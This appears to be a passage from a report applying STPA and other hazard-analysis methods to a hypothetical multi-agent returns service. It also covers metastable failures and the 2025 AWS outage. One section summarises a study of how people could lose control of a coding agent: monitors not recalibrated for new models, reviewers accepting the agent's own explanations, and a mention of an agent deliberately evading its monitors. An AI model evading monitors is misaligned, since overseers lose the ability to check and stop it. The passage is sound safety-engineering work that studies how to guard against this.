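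Retries can also keep a service from recovering. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) coined the term "metastable failure" for when a system stays in a bad state, typically overload, after the event that triggered it has passed. They consider such failures much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, a follow-up study of public incident reports, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. They attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to this pattern.

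*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Senders repeat each request every four steps until they get an answer. The server can clear the backlog from a short surge because it has room for five extra requests per step. If a longer surge leaves 20 requests overdue, they produce about five retries per step, which use up all the spare capacity. Beyond that point, the backlog keeps growing even after demand returns to 30. The server also uses capacity on retries of requests it has already served.

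Both sides of this exchange are behaving reasonably, since the server works through its queue and the sender tries to make sure that its request gets through. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that metastable failures generally arise when parts that are each stabilising on their own destabilise one another once connected. These failures can take forms other than overload. At a large gaming platform, for example, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down instead of settling. The engineer Marc Brooker strongly recommends the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thinks they overstate how new all this is, since control engineers have long known about such problems (Brooker, 2021). If he is right, that helps an analyst, because STPA already represents a system as a set of feedback loops.

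The retailer alone is unlikely to overload a payment company, since even 4,500 calls an hour is little more than one a second. Thousands of retailers whose agents react to an outage in the same way could overload it, though no single retailer would see that danger in its own diagram. The supervisor is much easier to overload. At two minutes per decision, one person can handle 30 approvals an hour. If 25 new requests arrive each hour and the agents resend every unanswered one hourly, the queue will keep growing once more than five requests are overdue.

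### Shared models and the limits of multiplication

People often estimate the reliability of an agent by multiplying the reliability of its steps. If a return takes 20 steps and each works 99% of the time, the chance that all of them work is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

About 730 of the retailer's 4,000 daily returns would then include at least one failed step. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a 100-step task and gets a success rate of 36.6%.

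The formula assumes that steps fail independently. In practice they share a model, a customer record and outside services, so one cause can stop many steps together. In one extreme case, an outage at the model's provider stops every step for 1% of the day, and nothing else goes wrong. Each step works 99% of the time, and 99% of returns succeed. The other 40 returns all fail within the same quarter of an hour. At the opposite extreme, no two failures fall on the same return, so 20% of returns have exactly one failed step. A failure rate of 1% per step can therefore produce a success rate for returns anywhere from 80% to 99%.

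The retailer might struggle more with 40 failures in 15 minutes than with 730 spread over a day, because one supervisor has to handle them. Multiplication also does not account for how far each error travels, and it treats every failed step as a failed task, even though most of the successful debates in Pitre and colleagues' sample contained errors.

A shared model can make agents fail together even when every service is running. Reid and colleagues (2025) call this "monoculture collapse". For example, all four of the retailer's agents might use the same model, which reads "03/04" as March 4 when the customer means April 3. The coordinator agent would then decide that the return is too late, the refund agent would decline to pay, and the message agent would write a refusal. If the retailer added another agent on the same model to check refusals, that agent would probably misread the date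 too.

Correlated errors can greatly weaken safeguards. Patel and colleagues, who work for the agent company Lyzr, propose giving the same task to several agents and taking a majority vote. If five agents each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.12% of cases. If all five always make the same mistake, the majority is wrong in 5% of cases, about 40 times as often. Patel and colleagues argue that errors are independent because the agents use different random seeds and sampling settings. But a new seed only changes which of its likely answers a model gives, so agents running the same model can still share errors learned in training.

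Pitre and colleagues found that agent teams using a single model had more recovery failures than mixed teams, and they think shared blind spots may be the reason. The single-model teams also had fewer communication failures, so a company that mixes models to avoid shared errors may get more communication failures where agents hand off work.

### Tasks that stop halfway

A task that runs through several services can finish in some and fail in others. Suppose the message agent has told a customer that a refund is on its way, and the stock agent has put the returned shoes back on sale, where someone else has bought them. The payment service then rejects the refund because the customer's card account has closed. The retailer can't recall the email, and it can't take back the shoes without upsetting the second customer. If the coordinator agent restarts the task from the beginning, it repeats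 the completed steps, so the first customer gets a second email promising the refund, which still hasn't arrived.

Engineers can group changes within one database so that all of them take effect or none do. An email company, a payment company and a warehouse have no such arrangement between them by default. Xie and colleagues cite a travel example from earlier research on planning agents, in which a cancelled flight left parallel bookings in conflict. The system had no check on its overall state and no way to roll the bookings back.

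Who can repair a half-finished task depends on who controls the agents and services involved. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In an open environment, agents interact on public infrastructure that no central authority governs. The retailer's four agents fall under singular governance, so the supervisor can pause them all. If the payment company put an agent in front of its service, the retailer would need the company's agreement to pause or correct that agent.

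### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon spread along several of these routes, though it involved no AI agents. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), by Amazon's cloud company, AWS, traces the outage to the automation that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. Other programs look up these addresses through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for DynamoDB's addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. The copies work independently so that the system keeps working if one fails.

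On the night of October 19, one Enactor was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. By the time it reached the main address for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan, and the late Enactor overwrote that plan with its own older one. The second Enactor then began its routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that had just come into force. This emptied the address record at 11:48 PM Pacific time. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to step in. The fault could occur only with at least two Enactors, so the redundancy meant to protect the system also made this failure possible.

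Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, but the disruption lasted another 12 hours. EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, depends on DynamoDB to maintain a lease on each of its physical servers, and leases had been expiring since the outage began. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's lease manager tried to renew them across the whole region. The work took so long that renewals timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS doesn't use that term. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the lease manager, and by 5:28 AM all the leases were back.

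The recovery then disrupted Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. EC2 could start new machines again, but a backlog delayed their network settings, and the load balancers began to use some of them before the settings had arrived. Healthy machines failed health checks, passed a little later, and failed again, so the system kept removing them and putting them back. This switching overloaded the health checks, and an automatic failover took still more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 AM engineers turned the automatic failover off.

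Two smaller failures in the same account resemble the problems of agents even more closely. Amazon's support site was designed to bypass its account-data system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Meanwhile, automation in Redshift, a data-analysis service, started replacing machines whose credentials had expired but could not launch the replacements. This left customers' clusters stuck partway through the change and unable to answer queries. Operators restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on October 21, almost 14 hours after the main disruption had ended.

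The account was written by the company responsible. It describes the mechanism in detail, often unflatteringly, but gives no total for customers' losses. Most of the controllers involved were performing routine tasks, such as applying a plan, renewing a lease or removing a machine that had failed a check. An agent that took over one of these tasks would need the same up-to-date information. It might notice something odd that a fixed rule would miss, but the outage provides no evidence on whether it would.

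### Incidents with AI agents

Known agent incidents, such as those at PocketOS and on Alexey Grigorev's course website, are simpler than a cascade in which an error passes from agent to agent and through several services until a business loses money. At PocketOS, a problem in a test environment led to a loss in a separate service through one agent and one command. Grigorev's loss also involved a single coding agent. Evidence for such cascades is thin and comes mainly from experiments and from outages in conventional software.

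Low adoption may explain part of this, and some cascades may go unnoticed. *MAESTRO* reports that faulty multi-agent runs often finish without any hard error signal. The double refund would also finish without one, because the case would be closed and an email sent as usual, even though $60 would be missing from the retailer's account.

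## Choosing a hazard analysis method

A cascade like the double refund may leave no error message, so the retailer should look for it before launch. Engineers have several established methods for this. The methods differ mainly in whether the analyst starts with the parts, a bad event, the intended design, the commands or everyday work. The starting point affects which causes the analyst is likely to notice.

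### Five searches for the same fault

In the hypothetical returns service, the refund agent pays twice because a reply from the payment service is lost. Each method analyzes this fault differently.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with individual components. The analyst lists them, asks how each could fail, and traces the effects on the rest of the system. One row of the retailer's table would list the connection to the payment service as the component, "no reply" as the failure mode, and a second payment as the effect. The analyst would identify that effect only by knowing that the refund agent retries. Teikari (2014) points out in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for Finland's nuclear safety research programme, that FMEA does not help the analyst think of failure modes. This is a particular problem for software, whose failure modes are mostly unknown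 in advance. FMEA could easily miss the case in which the coordinator agent hands over the same return twice, because every component is working.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) runs in the opposite direction. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst chooses one bad event and works downwards through its possible causes, using AND where several must occur together and OR where any one is enough. The smallest sets of causes that can produce the event are its minimal cut sets. For "the customer receives a second payment", one minimal cut set is:

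- the reply does not arrive in time
- the refund agent retries without checking whether the money has gone out
- the payment service accepts the repeated instruction

The retailer can prevent this double refund by removing any one of its three causes. An analyst can also use a fault tree to calculate how likely a failure is. If the causes in a cut set are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Here the system is designed so that the retry and the acceptance always follow a missing reply, so the chance of a double refund equals the chance of a missing reply. If one reply in 10,000 went missing and every request led to a refund, the retailer would make about 146 double payments a year, costing about $8,800.

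A fault tree traces the causes of only the event at its top. A tree for the second payment would leave out the shoes stuck on hold and the misleading email, and FTA offers no guidance on which events to analyze. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes FTA as especially effective for systems made up mostly of hardware.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team looks for deviations from the intended design. For each step of a process, the team combines guidewords such as "no", "more" and "other than" with properties such as flow, pressure or time. In the refund step, the payment service might be intended to pay once and reply within ten seconds. "No reply" then describes the lost reply, "more time" the late one, and "more payments" the double refund itself. "Other than" might lead the team to ask what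 happens if a reply concerns a different customer.

HAZOP works well when the team can state what each step should do. The retailer can do this for the payment service, but less easily for an agent that interprets an angry, ambiguous email. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) rejects HAZOP for an AI coding agent, partly because the method assumes well-defined steps with a clear intent. A team that studies one step at a time may also miss the effect of a late reply on the stock agent.

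STPA starts from commands. The analyst marks a refund as unsafe when the customer already has the money, then asks why the refund agent might still issue one. The reply could be lost or late, the coordinator agent could have handed over the return twice, or the customer record could be wrong. STPA therefore groups causes that an FMEA would spread across several rows or omit. It does not show how often any of them will occur.

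The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book, starts from how work is normally done. The analyst describes the system as a set of functions, each with up to six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and time. Two functions are coupled if the output of one serves as, for example, an input or a control for the other. The analyst then asks what would happen if several coupled functions varied at once, each within its acceptable range. Suppose the payment service normally replies in two to nine seconds. To shorten a holiday queue, the retailer's engineers cut the refund agent's waiting time from fifteen seconds to eight, while the supervisor skims approvals to keep up. Nothing has failed, but some customers now receive two refunds and nobody is likely to notice. FRAM is less useful for analyzing a lost reply, which is a discrete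 failure. It also requires observing people and systems at work, which the retailer cannot do before a trial run.

### Experiments with FTA, FMEA and STPA

Leveson's *STPA Primer* claims that STPA identifies every cause the other techniques do, and more. Many of the favourable comparisons come from people who helped develop STPA. Two studies by other researchers had more mixed results.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, recruited 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used FTA, FMEA and STPA once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system). The students had two hours of training in each technique and up to two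 hours to write software safety requirements. The students did not know the hypotheses.

| Average result | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement found | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 min | 94 min | 116 min |

STPA was significantly more effective than both FTA (p = 0.001) and FMEA (p = 0.021), and FMEA was more effective than FTA (p = 0.044). STPA also took significantly longer than FTA (p = 0.002) and FMEA (p = 0.006). The students rated STPA as more applicable to software than FMEA, but found no technique significantly easier to understand or use. STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time, so it took no longer per requirement.

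These p-values rest on nine group sessions, three for each technique. The STPA sessions averaged only four minutes less than the limit, so some groups might have needed longer to finish. The measure of output is also weaker than it looks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it "recall" and define it as:

recall = requirements reported with one technique ÷ requirements reported with all techniques

The researchers report these shares rather than the raw counts, although they have put the collected data online. The average shares for the three techniques add up to exactly 100%. They would add up to more if two techniques had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it only once in the total. Either the lists had nothing in common, which is unlikely, or the total includes duplicates. The figures therefore compare the lengths of the lists, and a group could score higher by splitting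 one requirement into two. They don't show how many of a system's hazards each technique found, or how serious those hazards were.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) checked for overlap between the hazards each method found. They studied a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One researcher had already found 22 hazards using STPA. A second, with 20 years of industry experience, found 21 using FMEA without seeing those results. Together they found 30 distinct hazards.

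The paper's text gives nine hazards as unique to STPA, but its list has eleven. The counts differ because two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the overlap is 11 STPA hazards but 13 FMEA hazards. The table uses the list and converts the paper's percentages for each hazard type to counts. A hazard can belong to more than one type.

| Type of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Only FMEA (8) | Both (11) |
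|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| System | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the STPA analyst listed unwanted braking after a false collision signal, while the FMEA analyst alone listed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker who impersonates a measuring device. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods found similar types of hazard and complemented each other. However, STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing messages, which matter most in the returns service.

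Each method had only one analyst, so nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The analyst using STPA missed eight of the 30 known hazards, and FMEA alone would have missed eleven. A more thorough STPA analyst might have found all eight, but a company has to rely on the analysis its staff actually carry out.

### Functional hazard assessment

Aircraft designers usually begin with a functional hazard assessment, also called functional hazard analysis. They list what the aircraft must do, ask what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong, and rate the severity. The retailer could do the same for the function "pay refunds" and would soon identify "pays the wrong amount" as a failure, but it would need another method to trace that failure to a missing reply.

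Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi (2026), in *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems*, applied functional hazard assessment, FTA and STPA to a system that warns pilots of a stall and can push the aircraft's nose down. They found 8 failure conditions with functional hazard assessment, 12 minimal cut sets with FTA and 31 unsafe control actions with STPA. They report that the other two methods missed nine of the unsafe control actions. The totals can't be used to rank the methods, because one failure condition can correspond to several unsafe control actions. The comparison is also limited because the same team carried out all three analyses and built fault trees only for the two most severe events.

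The first of their two examples of what STPA added is more convincing than the second. In the first, a nose-down push comes too late because a sensor keeps dropping out, a timing problem that the other methods could well miss. In the second, the system fails to announce an error in the angle-of-attack reading during extreme manoeuvres. The functional hazard assessment already included an unannounced angle-of-attack error and rated it catastrophic, so STPA seems to have added only the circumstances. Nanda and colleagues recommend using all three methods together, which makes sense for aircraft because certification also requires severity ratings and probabilities.

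Other comparisons also favour STPA. In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) preferred it to functional hazard analysis for systems with much interacting software. Leveson and colleagues at MIT reworked the wheel-brake example from ARP 4761, a standard aircraft safety process that includes functional hazard assessment. A mailing-list discussion, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, quotes their conclusion that STPA found hazards the process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2014) agreed that reworking an example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it. The MIT team could also see the earlier analysis before starting its own, an advantage the second analyst in Sulaman's study did not have.

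### Three methods applied to a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on AI agents. They applied three methods to a coding agent used inside the company that developed it, basing a generic version of the company on public documents. They asked how people might lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time.

One of the three was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method related to STPA for projects that exist only as a written plan. The analyst checks whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. AI companies do not publish a suitable plan, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled one from safety policies, reports and laws. Using STECA, they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, many of them commands or rules with no named owner. For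 example, the documents named someone who could expand the agent's use but nobody who could reduce it. A company may have filled such a gap without disclosing it. In the retailer's case, an analyst using STECA might find that the launch plan specifies who approves refunds above $200 but not who may change that limit.

STPA drew attention to delays. In one unsafe control action, the safety team shuts down an agent only after the agent has produced harmful output. The decision procedure may take too long, or the warning may sit in a queue. In either case, every component could be working as designed.

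FRAM produced four patterns of gradual or unnoticed weakening. In the first, the agent submits an explanation with its code, and a careful reviewer confirms the explanation instead of judging the code independently. In the second, exceptions to the rules accumulate while staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, so several safeguards weaken together. In the third, the existing monitors are not calibrated for a new model. In the fourth, tests increasingly reflect the agent's own judgements as its code fills the codebase. Carlucci and colleagues dropped two further patterns because one was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other amounted to ordinary software quality management.

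The analysis used STECA and STPA in their standard form but had to adapt FRAM, which assumes that technology varies little. An agent can respond differently to the same request, so the analysis treated its output as variable, much as it would a person's. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it would need a larger change to cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

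The study had no operational data, which is a particular limitation for FRAM. The method is meant to describe work as people actually do it, whereas public documents describe how companies intend it to be done. The patterns are therefore plausible, but the study offers no evidence that any has occurred. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest loss scenarios and FRAM patterns, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed what they considered. Other analysts might have drawn the system differently.

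The study also does not show that STECA, STPA and FRAM outperform the older methods. Carlucci and colleagues ruled out FTA, FMEA and HAZOP on theoretical grounds before they began, so they had no results to compare. They recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, which is sensible because each needs more detail than the last. But they ran the three in parallel and have not tested this order.

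### Ranking risks without probabilities

STPA gives no probabilities because it does not treat accidents as chains of random failures. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from similar pumps, but there is no comparable rate for a refund agent paying again after the money has arrived. In the current design, the agent pays again whenever a reply is late, so the frequency of repeat payments depends on how often replies are late. Teikari makes a similar point about ordinary software, which does the same thing every time in the same conditions. Analysts who apply FTA to software therefore skip the probability calculation and use the tree only to look for logical errors.

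Agents are less predictable, so a company can measure how often they go wrong in a given situation. Suppose the retailer changes the refund agent's instructions so that it checks before it retries, then tests it 1,000 times with a missing reply. If the agent never pays twice, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. During an hour-long outage with 167 refunds, that would mean at most 0.5 double payments on average. But the figure holds only for that model, those instructions and outages like the simulated one. STPA can help identify which situations to test. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) similarly suggests that STPA's loss scenarios could give risk assessments better inputs than an unstructured search would.

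Without such measurements, STPA produces a long, unranked list of findings. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because estimates from public documents would "give a false impression of quantitative grounding". But a company that has to decide what to fix first needs some kind of ranking.

*Development of functional safety requirements for DP driven servicing of wind turbines* (Puisa, 2019) ranks each safety requirement by the number of hazardous scenarios it protects against. By this measure, a rule that the payment service must reject repeated refund instructions would rank highly, because it covers lost replies, late replies and duplicate hand-offs. But an analyst can raise a requirement's rank by dividing one scenario into several. The count also gives a $60 loss the same weight as a $245,000 one.

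FMEA has a ranking built in, but it can mislead too. In the version that Sulaman and colleagues used, the analyst scores severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

The failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The attacker who impersonates a measuring device also had the maximum severity, but scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. A nuisance with scores of 2, 4 and 2 would rank above the attacker, at 16. The individual scores are judgements on a scale, so their products are not measurements.

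The retailer could instead rank its findings by the size of the possible loss, whether it can undo the loss, and whether staff could step in first. It has already asked the last two questions about coupling, and it can estimate all three without knowing how often a fault will occur. This approach tends to overrate severe events that almost never happen, so the retailer should add fault frequencies as it collects them.

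### Matching the method to the question

The table sets out when each method is most useful. The team sizes come from Teikari, who gives them as minimums.

| Method | Question | Design stage | Data needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STECA | Does every safety task have an owner, and every command feedback? | Written plan | A description of who will do what | A close reading of the plan, then checks on each gap |
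| Functional hazard assessment | How bad would it be if this function went wrong? | Early design | A list of functions | Low; simpler than FTA or STPA |
| STPA | When would this command be unsafe, and why might a controller give it? | Early design onwards | A control structure, but no failure rates | One analyst with a good knowledge of the method |
| HAZOP | How could this step depart from what the designers intended? | Detailed design or existing system | A clear intent for every step | At least four people, probably for several weeks |
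| FMEA | What happens if this part fails? | Nearly finished design | A list of parts and the ways they fail | At least four people |
| FTA | What could combine to cause this event, and how likely is it? | Nearly finished design | System documents, plus failure rates for a probability | One analyst, but trees for large systems can become unmanageable |
| FRAM | How could normal variation add up to harm? | Trial run or live operation | Observations of real work | Time spent watching staff and agents |

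STPA is the best place to start for the returns service because the retailer has few reliable failure rates, and most of the known routes to a double refund involve a command that is valid but wrong in its context. STPA missed eight hazards in the car study, which is a good reason to add a short FMEA of the payment service, the email service and the customer record. A fault tree for the second payment would be worth drawing if the payment company can supply figures for lost and late replies. FRAM can wait until a trial run, when there will be real work to observe.

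## Setting the losses and drawing the control structure

The first step of STPA is to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, and to whom. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The people invited to the user's meetings value timely notice, so a late notice is a loss to them, even though they never use the agent.

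### Losses and hazards for the returns service

For the invented returns service, the retailer chooses three losses:

- L-1, money: the retailer or a customer loses money that is rightfully theirs.
- L-2, customer privacy: someone learns private information about a customer without a right to it.
- L-3, ability to trade: the retailer cannot sell goods or take payments.

L-1 includes customers' money because otherwise an agent that never paid a refund would count as safe. Leveson and Thomas also recommend recording what the analysis leaves out. The retailer has excluded damage to its reputation, so an email that is merely rude is not a finding.

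The analysts next ask which states of the whole system could lead to these losses. To get a safety constraint, they invert each hazard.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The retailer has paid out more on a return than it owes. | L-1 | The retailer must not pay out more on a return than it owes. |
| H-2: A customer is still waiting for a refund after the promised date. | L-1, L-3 | Customers must receive the refunds they are owed by the promised date. |
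| H-3: A customer's private information is open to someone with no right to see it. | L-2 | Only people with a right to a customer's private information may have access to it. |
| H-4: The stock on sale or on order does not match what the retailer holds or needs. | L-1, L-3 | The stock on sale and on order must match what the retailer holds and needs. |

H-2 is linked to L-3 because if thousands of customers were waiting for refunds, many might dispute their original card payments, and the payment company could suspend the retailer's account.

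A constraint can also specify what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. In Leveson and Thomas's example, if two aircraft come too close, someone or something must detect this and prevent a collision. The retailer could add a constraint that if it has overpaid on a return, staff must find out soon enough to stop further overpayments. This constraint does not mention the 90-minute hold, because choosing a solution this early could keep the analysts from noticing a better one.

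A hazard can last much longer than the event that started it. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes how the company's reliability engineers adopted STAMP. Falzone and Sloss argue that a hazard's duration makes it easier for engineers to catch than any single failure. One Google system was in a hazardous state for weeks before it caused an outage in 2021. The returns service enters H-1 when the first extra $60 is paid out and stays there until the retailer recovers the money.

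### Component faults written as hazards

Like the lost reply, an order number invented by the refund agent is a possible cause rather than a hazard, though an engineer who knows language models might put it first on the list of hazards. A team that listed it there could miss another mistake that also leads to H-1, in which the agent has the right order but refunds two pairs of shoes instead of one.

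According to Leveson and Thomas, a hazard description should include the system, an unsafe condition of that system and the losses it could lead to, without mentioning any component. "The payment service does not reply" and "the model is out of date" both fail this check. Analysts should keep such entries for the fourth step, where they look for causes.

Entries also cause trouble if they are circular or describe a state the service needs in order to work. "The agents behave unsafely" is circular because the list of hazards is supposed to define "unsafe". "The agents can read customers' addresses" describes a necessary state, like an aircraft being in the air. Leveson and Thomas also suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, since a long list usually contains unnecessary detail and makes gaps harder to see.

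### Where to draw the boundary

Leveson and Thomas draw a system's boundary around the parts its designers can at least partly control. The payment service falls on both sides, so a practical boundary runs through the interface, with the retailer's instructions, settings and contract inside and the payment company's software outside.

The retailer then writes down its worst-case assumptions about whatever lies outside the system. For example, the payment service may carry out the same instruction twice, reply late or not reply at all. Even if the service rejects repeated instructions according to the payment company's documentation, the retailer should assume it may not until it has tested this.

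If the retailer left out the payment service, the analysis would stop when the refund agent sends its instruction, before any double payment. If the retailer included the customers' banks, the analysis would produce findings that nobody at the retailer could act on. Carlucci and colleagues faced a similar choice with their coding agent and drew the boundary around the company that developed it. They treated harm to society as a matter for a larger system, because an analysis of both would have been too diffuse to produce usable requirements.

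A boundary can also affect what counts as a hazard. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a Google system that copies road closures from an outside supplier onto Google Maps. The only hazard it defines is that Google Maps is out of sync with the supplier's closures, so a closed road missing from the supplier's list is not a hazard. That is reasonable, since Google can't inspect every road, but drivers can still arrive at a closed road that the map shows as open. Anyone who draws a boundary like this should record the gap and decide who is responsible for it.

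### Four conditions for control

The second step of STPA is to draw the control structure. Falzone and Sloss use four conditions from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* as a checklist. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. The table applies these conditions to two controllers in the returns service.

| Condition | Refund agent | Supervisor |
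|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay each customer what the retailer owes, once | Keep losses small |
| Action | Issue or cancel a refund | Approve refunds above $200, or pause the deployment |
| Model | What it has read about the case, interpreted with what the language model learned in training | A mental picture of how the service is running |
| Observation | Replies from the payment service | Approval requests and the agents' own reports |

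The refund agent meets all four conditions until a reply goes missing, after which it cannot observe the payment. The supervisor's view is always incomplete. A pause stops refunds of every size, but the supervisor sees only those above $200, so nothing in the normal course of work would reveal that a pause is needed.

Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so the designers supply it with wheel speeds to detect skidding. The refund agent has to pay each refund only once, so it must check whether money has already been sent for that return. The reliable source for this is the payment service's own list of payments. The supervisor has to stop a run of double payments, so it needs the total paid on each return, which nobody currently provides.

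### The ten control actions

The retailer's diagram has nine boxes. The supervisor is at the top, with the coordinator agent below it. The refund, stock and message agents are side by side on the next level, with the shared customer record beside them. The payment, inventory and email services are at the bottom. The stock agent can also order replacement goods from manufacturers through the inventory service.

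| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator agent | Delegate refund | Refund agent | The refund agent's entry in the customer record |
| Coordinator agent | Delegate stock task | Stock agent | The stock agent's entry in the customer record |
| Coordinator agent | Delegate message | Message agent | The message agent's entry in the customer record |
| Refund agent | Issue refund | Payment service | A reply that confirms or rejects the payment |
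| Refund agent | Cancel refund | Payment service | A reply that shows whether the cancellation came in time |
| Stock agent | Adjust stock | Inventory service | The new stock count |
| Stock agent | Place purchase order | Inventory service | An order number at once, and a delivery notice days later |
| Message agent | Send email | Email service | A notice that the service accepted the email, and another if it bounces |
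| Supervisor | Approve refund | Refund agent | The agent's request beforehand and its entry in the customer record afterwards |
| Supervisor | Pause deployment | All four agents | A signal from each agent that it has stopped |

The table shows several weaknesses. The coordinator agent's only information about each delegated task comes from the agent that carried it out. "Cancel refund" will nearly always come too late to work as a safeguard, because money currently leaves within seconds. The email service can report that it accepted a message, but not that the message went to the right customer. After a pause, the supervisor knows that the agents have stopped but not whether the payment service still has instructions to carry out.

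The control structure shows the refund agent's request for approval as feedback, although it prompts the supervisor to act. Leveson and Thomas make the same distinction for pilots, who can declare an emergency and expect air traffic control to respond but have no authority over it. They add that confusing a command with feedback rarely affects the results much, because the analyst will usually find the same problem a step later.

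The three delegations need more detail than a label on an arrow. McDermott and Folds (2024) point out in *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems* that when one person or machine delegates authority to another, the two may need to communicate the intent, the rules, the plan, and any capabilities and limitations. When the coordinator agent told the refund agent to refund "the shoes" on an order with two pairs, it conveyed the intent only vaguely. A better instruction would identify the returned pair, give the amount owed, and state that the refund agent has no authority to pay more.

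The diagram omits the engineers who write the agents' instructions and set the $200 limit. Klein and colleagues include the engineering team in their Google Maps diagram, as a controller that can change the software's logic. The retailer should add its engineers in the same way after its first pass, because a careless change to the limit could affect every refund at once.

### Google's modelling lessons

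Garrett Holthaus is a technical writer who helped develop Google's STPA training. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, he says a typical control structure at the company has 10 to 15 boxes, but an analysis can be useful with fewer. One real diagram had only four boxes, and it immediately showed that one controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

Software engineers more often draw dataflow diagrams, which show how data moves between components. Holthaus gives an example with 33 boxes and calls it simple by Google's standards. Falzone and Sloss mention diagrams with more than 100 boxes and say that such diagrams are almost always incomplete or out of date. Even a small, accurate dataflow diagram does not distinguish commands from feedback or show which component controls which. In a dataflow diagram of the returns service, the same kind of arrow would represent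 the payment service's reply and the refund agent's entry in the customer record, although only the reply is direct evidence of a payment.

Holthaus finds that developers usually design the command path carefully but spend much less time on feedback, if they consider it at all. The Google Maps system shows what can go wrong. The supplier provides a series of snapshots, each a complete list of closed roads. A program called the Snapshot Differ compares each snapshot with the previous one and issues a command to add or delete a closure wherever they differ.

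Suppose 25th Street first appears in the second snapshot, but the command to add it never takes effect. The street is also in the third snapshot, so the Snapshot Differ finds no change and issues no command. Google Maps will keep showing the street as open, because the program treats the last snapshot as the current state of the map and gets no feedback to correct it. Klein and colleagues found this flaw with STPA before it caused an incident. Their revised diagram adds feedback about the closures actually on the map.

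Klein and colleagues emphasise that no component failed, although something must have stopped the command from taking effect. Commands do occasionally get lost, and a system that compares its own records only with each other will not detect the loss. The returns service has the same flaw, because the coordinator agent closes a case when the customer record shows a successful refund, without checking what the payment service has paid.

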